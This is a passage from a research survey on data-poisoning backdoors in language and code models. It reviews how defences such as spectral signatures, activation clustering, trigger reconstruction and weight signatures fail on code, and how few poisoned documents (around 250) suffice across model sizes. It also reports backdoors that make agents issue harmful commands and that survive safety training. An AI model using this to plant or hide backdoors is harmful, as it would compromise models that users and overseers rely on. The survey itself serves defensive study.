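| 100,000 | 1.1% | 76.0% | 22.8% |

The last row happens to resemble the 72.0% of answers in German, but the constants were not fitted to the data, and $L$ measures the strength of a trait rather than how often it appears. The formula is useful for the pattern it predicts. It correctly predicts that unrelated data doesn't help, as the rate fell to zero when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. It also predicts a minimum number of poisoned examples, because $L$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is.

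Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit the account too. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that an instruction to answer in German shifts it. In a model trained only on poison, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the trigger name and 51 for prompts with other names, too little to affect the answers. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 units with the trigger name and almost nothing without it. This is what one would expect if training had linked most of the trait in the first model to something other than the name, although the comparison involves only one model of each kind.

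Some results contradict the formula. Under the formula, $L$ cannot exceed $a/(a+c)$ without clean data, however much poison there is. With these constants, that limit is about 3%. Yet Gemma-3-4b, a smaller Google model, answered every triggered question in German after training on 200,000 poisoned lists alone. When the clean data match perfectly, the formula also puts the best mixture at half poison. The measured peaks were at 30% and 35% poison, which would require a $q$ of about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean prompts differed from the poisoned ones in little more than the name.

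The regression also doesn't model the training process. It has no batches, so it can't explain why the backdoor needs about one poisoned example per batch. It also doesn't explain the effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from an equal mixture of poisoned and clean lists. With plain gradient descent, it didn't learn this at any of the three learning rates tried. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter, all nine runs learned the backdoor within the first few epochs, but six later lost it completely while still training on the same poisoned data.

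## Defences built for image classifiers, tested on code models

Li and colleagues' unlearning, the modified loss of Yang, Zhou and colleagues, and pruning all change the model. Other defences look for traces of an attack, either in the training data or in the finished model. Researchers developed the best-known of these for image classifiers between 2018 and 2021, and all of them make some use of a classifier's short list of classes. An attack designed against a known defence often weakens it, so results against ordinary attacks show roughly the best a defence can do.

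### Spectral signatures

After the attack with the patched frogs, the class "truck" contains two groups, the real trucks and the frogs. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that a trained network's features separate the two. The trigger alone predicts the label, so training has every reason to amplify it. Their defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
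2. For each class, compute the features $R(x_i)$ of every training image at a late layer, and subtract the class average $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred features vary most, called the top singular vector, and give each image the score
$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as an attacker might have added, and retrain from scratch.

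The direction $v$ should point from the trucks to the frogs if there are enough frogs and they are far enough away. If poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and the average features of the two groups differ by $\Delta$, the gap adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ in the direction of $\Delta$. Suppose the natural variance is 1 in every direction and the gap is 8. With 500 frogs among 5,000 trucks, $\varepsilon$ is 9.1% and the extra variance is 5.3, so $v$ points at the frogs. Their average score is then about 54, compared with 1.5 for the trucks. If only 1% of the class is poisoned, the extra variance is 0.6, and a natural difference between trucks, such as their colour, could easily vary more. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest natural variance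 in any direction. This condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, requires a gap of 7.7 standard deviations when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5 when 1% is.

The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark to one class. With 500, it left at most 7 in the data when the network was a ResNet, but 23 in one test with a VGG network. With 250 and a ResNet, it usually left only a few, but 57 in the worst case. The backdoor in that case was unusually weak, succeeding 74.2% of the time. Retraining on the filtered data cut this to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of such images that a network trained on clean data misclassifies in the same way. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method depends on learned features.

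### Spectral signatures on code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, first applied the method to code, using models that predict a function's name from its body. They had to adapt it in three ways. Because the outputs are sequences of words rather than classes, they scored the whole training set together instead of one class at a time. They also had to choose which part of the network to use as the features, which was not obvious. Finally, their triggers were added statements that never run, and these affected the features in several directions at once, so they measured how far each example lies from the average along the top $k$ singular vectors together, and settled on $k = 10$.

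The table shows results for Java when the attacker wants the model to give every triggered function the same name. The trigger was either one fixed statement or a statement drawn at random from a large family. One model takes a sequence of code tokens as input, while the other, code2seq, takes paths through the program's syntax tree. For each model, the table shows results with the features that worked better overall.

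| Model and trigger | Poison rate | Poison removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Sequence model, random | 1% | 3.9% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Sequence model, random | 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| code2seq, fixed | 1% | 64.5% | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| code2seq, random | 1% | 34.2% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| code2seq, random | 5% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 31.6% |

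At a 5% poisoning rate the method removed nearly all the poison, but at 1% it often failed, as expected from the variance formula. The choice of features mattered just as much. For code2seq, the method caught only 6.0% of the poison in the last row when it used the encoder's output (a summary of the input program), but 96.0% when it used the vectors that the model draws on to generate each word.

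After a defence removed 96% of the poisoned functions, the attack still worked almost a third of the time. The training set had about 490,000 clean functions and 26,000 poisoned ones, so roughly 1,000 poisoned functions remained. On a similar task, Wang, Yang and colleagues needed only 20 for a success rate above 80%. A defence can therefore remove a high percentage of the poisoned functions and still leave more than enough for an attack to work.

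*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) confirms on newer models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, that the share of poison removed is only weakly related to how well the defence works. The models were used to describe Python functions in English. Across 252 combinations of attack and defence settings, the rank correlation was 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the defence's success much better, with a correlation of 0.76.

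Most later work on code had kept the setting $k = 10$. Le and colleagues compared it with values from 1 to 50 for three kinds of trigger at three poison rates. By their count, other settings did better in six of the nine cases and lowered attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. But in one of the six, $k = 10$ and the alternative both reduced attack success to zero, so security improved in only five. The largest improvement was for a random trigger at a 5% poison rate, where attack success fell from 100% to 4.3%.

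The best $k$ depended on the poison rate. At 1%, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when $k$ was 10 or more, and 97.8% of the time when it was 3 or less. The variance formula suggests that this is because a rare trigger adds little variance, so its direction ranks well below the top few and a small $k$ misses it. At 5% and 10%, Le and colleagues recommend a small $k$, but the average differences between small and large $k$ were only 6.4 and 1.5 points, well within the uncertainty they report.

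Surprisingly, the defence did worse at high poison rates, and at 10% the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. This probably reflects the design of the experiment more than the method. Every setting removed either 10% or 15% of the training data. That is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples at a 1% poison rate, but at most 1.5 times the number at 10%, which leaves little room for error.

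A smaller test on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with a 1% poison rate, gave mixed results. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 halved attack success for two triggers, from 100% to 50% for one and from 25% to 12.5% for the other. The fixed trigger still worked every time, even though only about one in 1,200 of the remaining examples was poisoned. All of these success rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test used very few triggered examples.

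Le and colleagues also found that, with CodeBERT's features, the poisoned functions the defence missed were longer and more complex than the ones it caught. With CodeT5's features, the missed functions were shorter and simpler. Ordinary properties of code, such as length and complexity, evidently influence the scores and can hide the trigger.

### Models that write code

The evidence on models that write code is more limited and less consistent. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied spectral signatures to code-completion models with 350 million parameters. For every attack but one, discarding the 2% of training data with the highest scores removed more than half of the poison, and discarding 3% removed 80%. For the remaining attack, removing 80% of the poison required discarding 60% of the data. These detection rates are respectable, but the fifth of the poison that remains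 may still be enough to plant the backdoor.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) reports much weaker results for three models that turn English descriptions into Python. The attack replaced secure programs in the training data with insecure ones that do the same job and left the descriptions unchanged, so there was no trigger. In the best case, with 240 of 1,200 training examples poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 120 examples, of which 60 were poisoned. Flagging 120 at random would have caught about 24. With CodeBERT, the method did worse than chance at that poison rate.

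The choice of features may explain much of this. Improta applied the spectral method to the encoder's output, but the encoder receives only the English description, which looks the same whether the program that follows is secure or not. Semgrep, a tool that searches the code itself for known insecure patterns without using a model, caught 149 of the 240 and wrongly flagged 38 clean examples.

### Activation clustering

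Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar idea. A network classifies a real truck as a truck because of its wheels and shape, and a frog image with a patch added as a truck because of the patch, so its internal activity should differ between the two. After training the network on the suspect data, they record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and group them by label. They then reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

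K-means splits every class into two clusters, even a clean one, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Size is one clue, because clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70 to 30 as the most uneven case, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A more reliable check is to retrain without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model classifies it. The new model will mostly classify patched frogs as frogs, even though they were labelled as trucks, and real trucks as trucks.

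On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The film review result shows that the method can work on text as long as there are labels. However, all of these attacks poisoned a large share of the target class, at least 10%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues found that rare triggered images lie among the clean images of the target class, which points to the same weakness.

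Dividing CIFAR-10 by label concentrates the poisoned images, so that 500 of them make up 9.1% of one class instead of 1% of the dataset. It also removes the differences between classes. Without labels, splitting the dataset into two clusters would more likely separate animals from vehicles than poisoned images from clean ones. The training data for a model that writes programs has no such labels. Its examples differ in length, purpose and style, and any of these could determine the split.

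In Improta's tests on data with no poison, some versions of activation clustering passed 99% of the examples, while another passed only 39% and flagged the rest as poison. On poisoned data, the best F1 score was 0.40. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poison found, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

*CoProtector* (2021) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on a code search model. In every setting, at least 36.8% of the examples the defences discarded were clean, rising to over 89.4% at poison rates below 1%. The model ranks programs rather than writing them, so false alarms on this scale are not limited to code generation.

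When Schuster and colleagues tested both defences on code completion models, they had to supply known poisoned examples, which a defender would have only if they already knew about the attack. The clustering defence needed these examples to identify the poisoned cluster, and the spectral defence needed them to set the threshold for its scores.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) instead tries to work out what the trigger would have to be. For each class $t$, it searches for a mask $m$, which says how much of each pixel to cover, and a pattern $\Delta$ to cover it with, by minimising

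$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta,\; t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel and the $x_i$ are clean images. The first term rewards patterns that make the model assign every image to class $t$, and the second penalises covering much of the picture. Turning every image into a truck normally requires a large change. If a tiny patch is enough for one class and not for the others, that class is probably the target.

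The method assumes that the trigger is small and the same in every image. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) notes that triggers that change the whole picture, like a photo filter, evade the method.

This search needs a short list of classes and pixels that can be adjusted smoothly, and free text has neither. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens, and the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, explain that attempts to optimise the trigger and output together oscillate without converging. When an attacker poisons ordinary prompts without using a trigger, the defender has no trigger to reconstruct.

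BAIT, a scanner for language models, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has the first token of the attacker's text, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each vocabulary token in turn to a set of clean prompts, and flags the model as suspicious if it continues all of them in the same way.

BAIT looks for text that a model produces in response to many different prompts, which does not work well on code. Ordinary programs are full of standard phrases, so a clean model also continues many different prompts identically. For instance, it may list the months after the word "month". A backdoored model can write the same flaw with different variable names each time, so its outputs look varied. Yan and colleagues found that BAIT recovered the planted flaw in only 36 of 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters,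 even when they gave it the correct first token.

CodeScan, a scanner published in March 2026, compares the structure of generated code instead of its exact wording. The defender chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 harmless prompts that could lead the model to produce it. For each candidate first token, CodeScan collects the model's continuations, replaces names and constants with placeholders, and groups continuations with the same structure. If one structure dominates, a second language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether it contains the vulnerability.

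With each scan limited to six hours, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right flaw in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19. CodeScan's false-alarm rate was about 7%, but with so few clean models the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

CodeScan's accuracy probably comes largely from the language model that judges the code. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and had that model inspect every set of continuations, it also flagged all 84 poisoned models and only 3 of the 27 clean ones, but took about three times as long. The test was lenient, because a scan that ran out of time could still use the continuations from the correct first token. CodeScan can find only flaws on the defender's list, whereas *Neural Cleanse* checks every class. A positive result also doesn't prove that an attacker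 was involved, since a model could learn the same insecure pattern from careless public code.

### Signatures in the weights

Fields and colleagues proposed the cheapest test of all, which needs neither data nor a single run of the model. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class. When training uses an example with features $z$, the row for class $t$ changes by

$$\eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,z$$

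where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_t$ is the predicted probability of class $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the example has that label and 0 otherwise. Only examples labelled $t$ add a positive multiple of their features to the row. For an ordinary class, those are images of one kind of object. For the target class, they also include triggered images from every other class. If the features are never negative, the weights in the target's row should end up higher on average than those in the other rows.

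To measure this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute

$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Suppose five classes have averages of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.05. The top two differ by 0.06 and the whole range is 0.08, so $Q$ is 0.75, which would be a strong sign of a backdoor.

They tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers of many designs. When the trigger was a coloured patch, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For photo filters, the paper's text reports 2% missed at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table gives 16.3% missed at that rate, so the method's performance on filters is uncertain. The signature was stronger when more of the training data was poisoned, and the poisoned share ranged from 2% to 50%.

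Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in code models. They used versions of CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ that classify code by deciding either whether a program is vulnerable or whether two programs do the same thing. The attackers' triggers worked more than 80% of the time in 24 of the 27 poisoned models. Yet plots of the two classes' weights showed no shift towards higher values for the target class in any of the poisoned models.

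They suggest two reasons. Code models are larger than the image models, so the backdoor's effect may be spread over more weights. Triggers in code may also be subtler than a photo filter and so take smaller weight changes to learn.

Their own results count against the first explanation. In one experiment, they froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier, so the effect could not spread through the rest of the network. Attacks triggered by a renamed variable still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and there was still no clear shift. Size is also a weak explanation for the fully trained models, because the smallest, CodeT5-small, has about 60 million parameters, fewer than the VGG networks in the image benchmark. The second explanation remains possible, but they did not test it.

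There are two further explanations, both mathematical. First, according to Reese and colleagues, the signature arises when the final features are non-negative. Most image networks guarantee this by setting negative values to zero, but the features that reach a transformer's last layer usually take both signs, so adding positive multiples of them to a row need not raise its average. Second, both tasks have only two classes, and so two rows. The second-largest average is therefore also the smallest, and $Q$ equals 1 for every model, clean or poisoned. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour instead compared the two distributions by eye, but without other classes there is no normal range to compare the target with.

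The test failed on these classifiers in the experiments, which did not include models that write code. The last layer of a code-writing model has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Training the model to write a flaw made of common tokens would change rows that ordinary code also trains heavily, so a signature would probably be even harder to find.

### Code, generation or size

Some of these failures come from code itself. On models that only search or describe programs, spectral signatures missed poison and both data filters raised many false alarms. In the experiments on describing programs, the attacker's output was always the same, much like a class label, so the difficulty of long outputs can't explain the failures there. Ordinary differences between programs make the trigger harder to detect, and a trigger made of code can take many forms. Better settings help, as the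 results for larger $k$ at low poison rates show.

Generating code also removes the classes that activation clustering and trigger reconstruction depend on, and it lets an attacker put all the evidence of poisoning in the answer. Improta's experiment introduced generation and removed the trigger at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. The results for most attacks in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* suggest that generating code does not by itself hide poison from spectral signatures.

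There is little evidence that model size is the cause. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour looked for the weight signature in small, base and large versions of CodeT5, all fine-tuned on the same poisoned data, and found no shift in any. The few tests of spectral signatures on larger models differ from the other tests in more than size, so they can't isolate its effect.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Best result on images | Result on code | Code tasks tested |
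|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data, a trained model, a guess at the amount of poison | At most 7 of 500 poisoned images left, with a ResNet | From nearly all poison removed to worse than chance | Describing, searching, completing and writing code |
| Activation clustering | Training data with labels, a trained model | Over 99.9% accuracy | Many false alarms | Searching and writing code |
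| Trigger reconstruction | A trained model, clean inputs, a list of classes | Finds small patches but not filters | No direct counterpart; CodeScan recovered the flaw in 81 of 84 models | Completing code |
| Weight signatures | The last layer's weights | 2% missed, 3.8% false alarms | No visible shift | Classifying code |

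## Scaling experiments: how much poison is needed and how long it lasts

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both detect poison less reliably when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. If an attacker can plant only a fixed number of examples, that share shrinks as training sets grow. The backdoor also weakens if its success depends on that share rather than on the number of poisoned examples.

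Vision papers usually report the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this percentage the standard measure of an attacker's budget, but argue that it makes comparisons between datasets of different sizes invalid. When Abad and colleagues compared triggers in 2023, they tested rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and kept each training set the same size by replacing clean images with poisoned ones. In such a design, the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned images rise together, so the results can't show which of them matters.

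### A fixed number of poisoned images

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data, one has to hold the number fixed and vary the amount of clean data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) did this with models trained on captioned photographs, like OpenAI's CLIP, rather than with ordinary image classifiers. In these models, one network turns an image into features, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the features of matching pairs similar. The model then classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog".

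Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the features of two unrelated images become once both carry the trigger, because estimating attack success for every dataset size would have taken too many training runs. In one backdoored model, the average similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs, a difference of roughly five standard deviations.

With 300 poisoned images, this measure stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million examples, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed effective in datasets of up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million. The number of poisoned images therefore mattered much more than the poison rate, but enough clean data could still weaken a backdoor that relied on few poisoned images.

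Their attacks on single images suggest the same limit. Three poisoned examples among 3 million made the model misclassify the chosen image 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million did so only 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. The evidence is weak, though, because the two datasets differ in more than size.

No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on an ordinary image classifier trained with labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests at a fixed poisoning rate of 1% are evidence against using the rate as a general measure, but they don't establish that a fixed number of poisoned images would work.

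### 250 documents at every model size

In the largest test of how much poison is needed, Souly and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models also had more clean data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

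Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and counted it as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but the increase exceeded 200 with 250 or 500.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, so their share was

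$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

That is one poisoned document for roughly every billion tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The poison rate differed by a factor of 22 between the two models, but the result was the same.

Souly and colleagues call the required number of poisoned documents "near-constant", and their main experiment does not support a stronger claim. Its results are consistent with a minimum anywhere between 100 and 250 documents for each model size, so the minimum could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. The training curves also support near-constancy, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

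A second experiment varied the poison rate more directly, from 0.1% to 5%. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, and taught it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Runs with the same number of poisoned samples had similar success, even at very different poison rates. Souly and colleagues also poisoned three checkpoints from different points in Pythia's pretraining, the last of which had trained on four times as much clean data as the first. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor equally fast.

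### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results over a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the number of poisoned examples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

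They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. For $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^k}$$

with $b$ around 0.9. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)/0.223\big)}{\ln(1/b)}$$

The numerator is 3.33 for 1,000 examples and 3.88 for 100,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about 17% more poison, whatever the exact value of $b$. The corresponding formula for Llama implies about 11% more. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these figures are weak evidence about datasets outside the tested range.

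The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples that the attack on GPT-3.5 required from 20 to 90. The number required therefore depends on the training setup as well as the model.

The Llama experiment also did not test whether adding more harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was to refuse, would dilute the poison. The dataset contained one such request for every poisoned example, and only the ordinary, harmless instructions increased a hundredfold. The result shows that unrelated clean data hardly dilutes the poison, while Clarke and colleagues found that closely matched clean data can even strengthen it.

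*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the image experiments on a language model. Its system, from a project at Anthropic, classifies a user's request as harmful or harmless. With only two possible answers, the task avoids the difficulty of long outputs while keeping text as the input. The attacker has access to the training data and wants harmful requests to pass whenever they contain the trigger.

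Bowers and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, with three runs per setting. With 32 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time at all three sizes, even though the poisoned share of the data fell from 0.4% to 0.1% as the dataset grew. This is a narrower test than the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 because the dataset grew only fourfold.

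The number of poisoned examples needed depended on how precise a rule the classifier had to learn. When the training data also contained correctly labelled examples with text similar to the trigger, 32 poisoned examples were no longer enough, and the attack needed 256. In a test on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, whose training data also included such examples, 32 poisoned examples made the backdoor work on 67 of 100 inputs, and 128 made it work on all 100. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

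The evidence for code models is only indirect. In experiments on describing Java functions, for example, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor at two different training-set sizes. Nobody seems to have tested a fixed number of poisoned examples across a wide range of dataset sizes on a model that writes programs.

### When the count should matter more than the rate

Training with small batches makes it less surprising that the number of poisoned examples matters. If poison is rare, nearly every poisoned example is the only one in its batch, and its contribution to that update depends on the batch size and the learning rate but not on the size of the dataset. More clean data only adds steps between poisoned examples, so its effect depends on how much of the backdoor those steps erase.

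A rough model makes this precise. Suppose that each poisoned example adds one unit to the strength of the backdoor, and that each clean step removes a small fraction $f$ of the strength accumulated so far. If $k$ poisoned examples are spread evenly over $T$ steps, the final strength is about

$$S = k\,\frac{1 - e^{-fT}}{fT}$$

When clean training erases little ($fT$ much smaller than 1), $S$ is close to $k$, so it depends on the total number of poisoned examples. When clean training erases a lot ($fT$ much larger than 1), $S$ is close to $k/(fT)$, so it depends on the number of poisoned examples per step, $k/T$. A fixed number of poisoned examples should therefore work in ever larger datasets only if clean training erases the backdoor slowly.

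Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments match both halves of this prediction. The number of poisoned examples governed success, and further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor only slowly. The model's predictions are less accurate for fine-tuning. Suppose that 100,000 clean examples erase 95% of an early poisoned example's effect, so that $fT = 3$. Spreading the poison evenly through the same training would leave 32% of the total effect, so the attacker would need about three times as much poison. The fit for Llama implies only 11% more. Perhaps later poisoned examples restore a fading backdoor more easily than they could create a new one, an effect the model ignores.

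### Backdoors that later training removes

The experiments on persistence seem to contradict one another. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, then on clean instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Another experiment imitated safety training by using German questions with English answers. This training directly opposed the backdoor, which made models write German. In GPT-3.5, 100 of these examples reduced attack success to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero, even though that backdoor had been introduced during pretraining.

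How well a backdoor works at first doesn't predict how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in Pythia using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, and trained until all three backdoors worked almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one that at first faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

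In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor planted during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

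The models then went through clean preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind people prefer. Sanderson and colleagues tried two methods, and both brought attack success close to zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses them to train a second model, whose scores guide the first. The main DPO test started from a weaker backdoor, with only 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, but DPO had the same effect in the smallest model even when 4% were poisoned.

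Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because further experiments suggested that traces of it remained. A success rate of zero shows that the model no longer responds to the trigger, but its weights may still differ from what they would have been without poison.

### A backdoor that survived

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three clean training stages to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent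 issue a harmful command.

Hu and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 samples contains the harmful command. This suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but it is much higher than the success rate for a single sample. The table shows both measures after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs. One type of trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string.

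| Model size | Natural trigger, at least one of 32 | Natural trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Results varied widely between training runs. The middle model's result ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% of prompts with the natural trigger, and the largest model's ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% with the rare trigger. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the two sets of prompts involved different kinds of tasks.

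The two measures together show that success was concentrated on certain prompts. If each sample had a 1.8% chance of success on every prompt, at least one of 32 samples would succeed on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, and differences between training runs explain only a small part of the gap. An average success rate can therefore be low even when the backdoor is much more reliable on a few kinds of request.

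The clean training stages after supervised fine-tuning barely changed the natural trigger's success rate in the largest model. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was 30.2% before supervised fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the increase doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. Models trained without poison never issued the harmful command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on comparable prompts without the trigger.

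### What differs between the experiments

| Model | Stage with poison | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Pretraining | More pretraining | Slow decline |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Pretraining | Examples of the opposite behaviour | Near zero |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 ordinary instructions | Near zero |
| Llama 3 and Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | Instruction tuning | Preference training towards refusal | Near zero |
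| Qwen3, 4 billion | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Natural trigger still works on 92.7% of prompts |

In the Pythia experiments, a small amount of opposing data removed a backdoor introduced during pretraining, so backdoors from pretraining don't always last. The experiments on pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in several ways besides the training stage, and any of these may explain why some backdoors lasted longer than others.

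Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Sanderson and colleagues tested 250 prompts, so a success rate of 1.8% would mean four or five successes, which most people would call close to zero. By the single-sample measure, Hu and colleagues' rare trigger hardly survived either. The natural trigger survived by any measure, with a single-sample success rate of 50.9%.

Hu and colleagues' main runs used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, while Sanderson and colleagues' stronger backdoor used 90 examples. More poison might make a backdoor last longer, as well as work better at first. Hu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning went through about 144,000 examples five times, so a shortage of clean training doesn't explain why their backdoor survived. However, their DPO stage was gentle, with a fifth of the learning rate that Sanderson and colleagues used.

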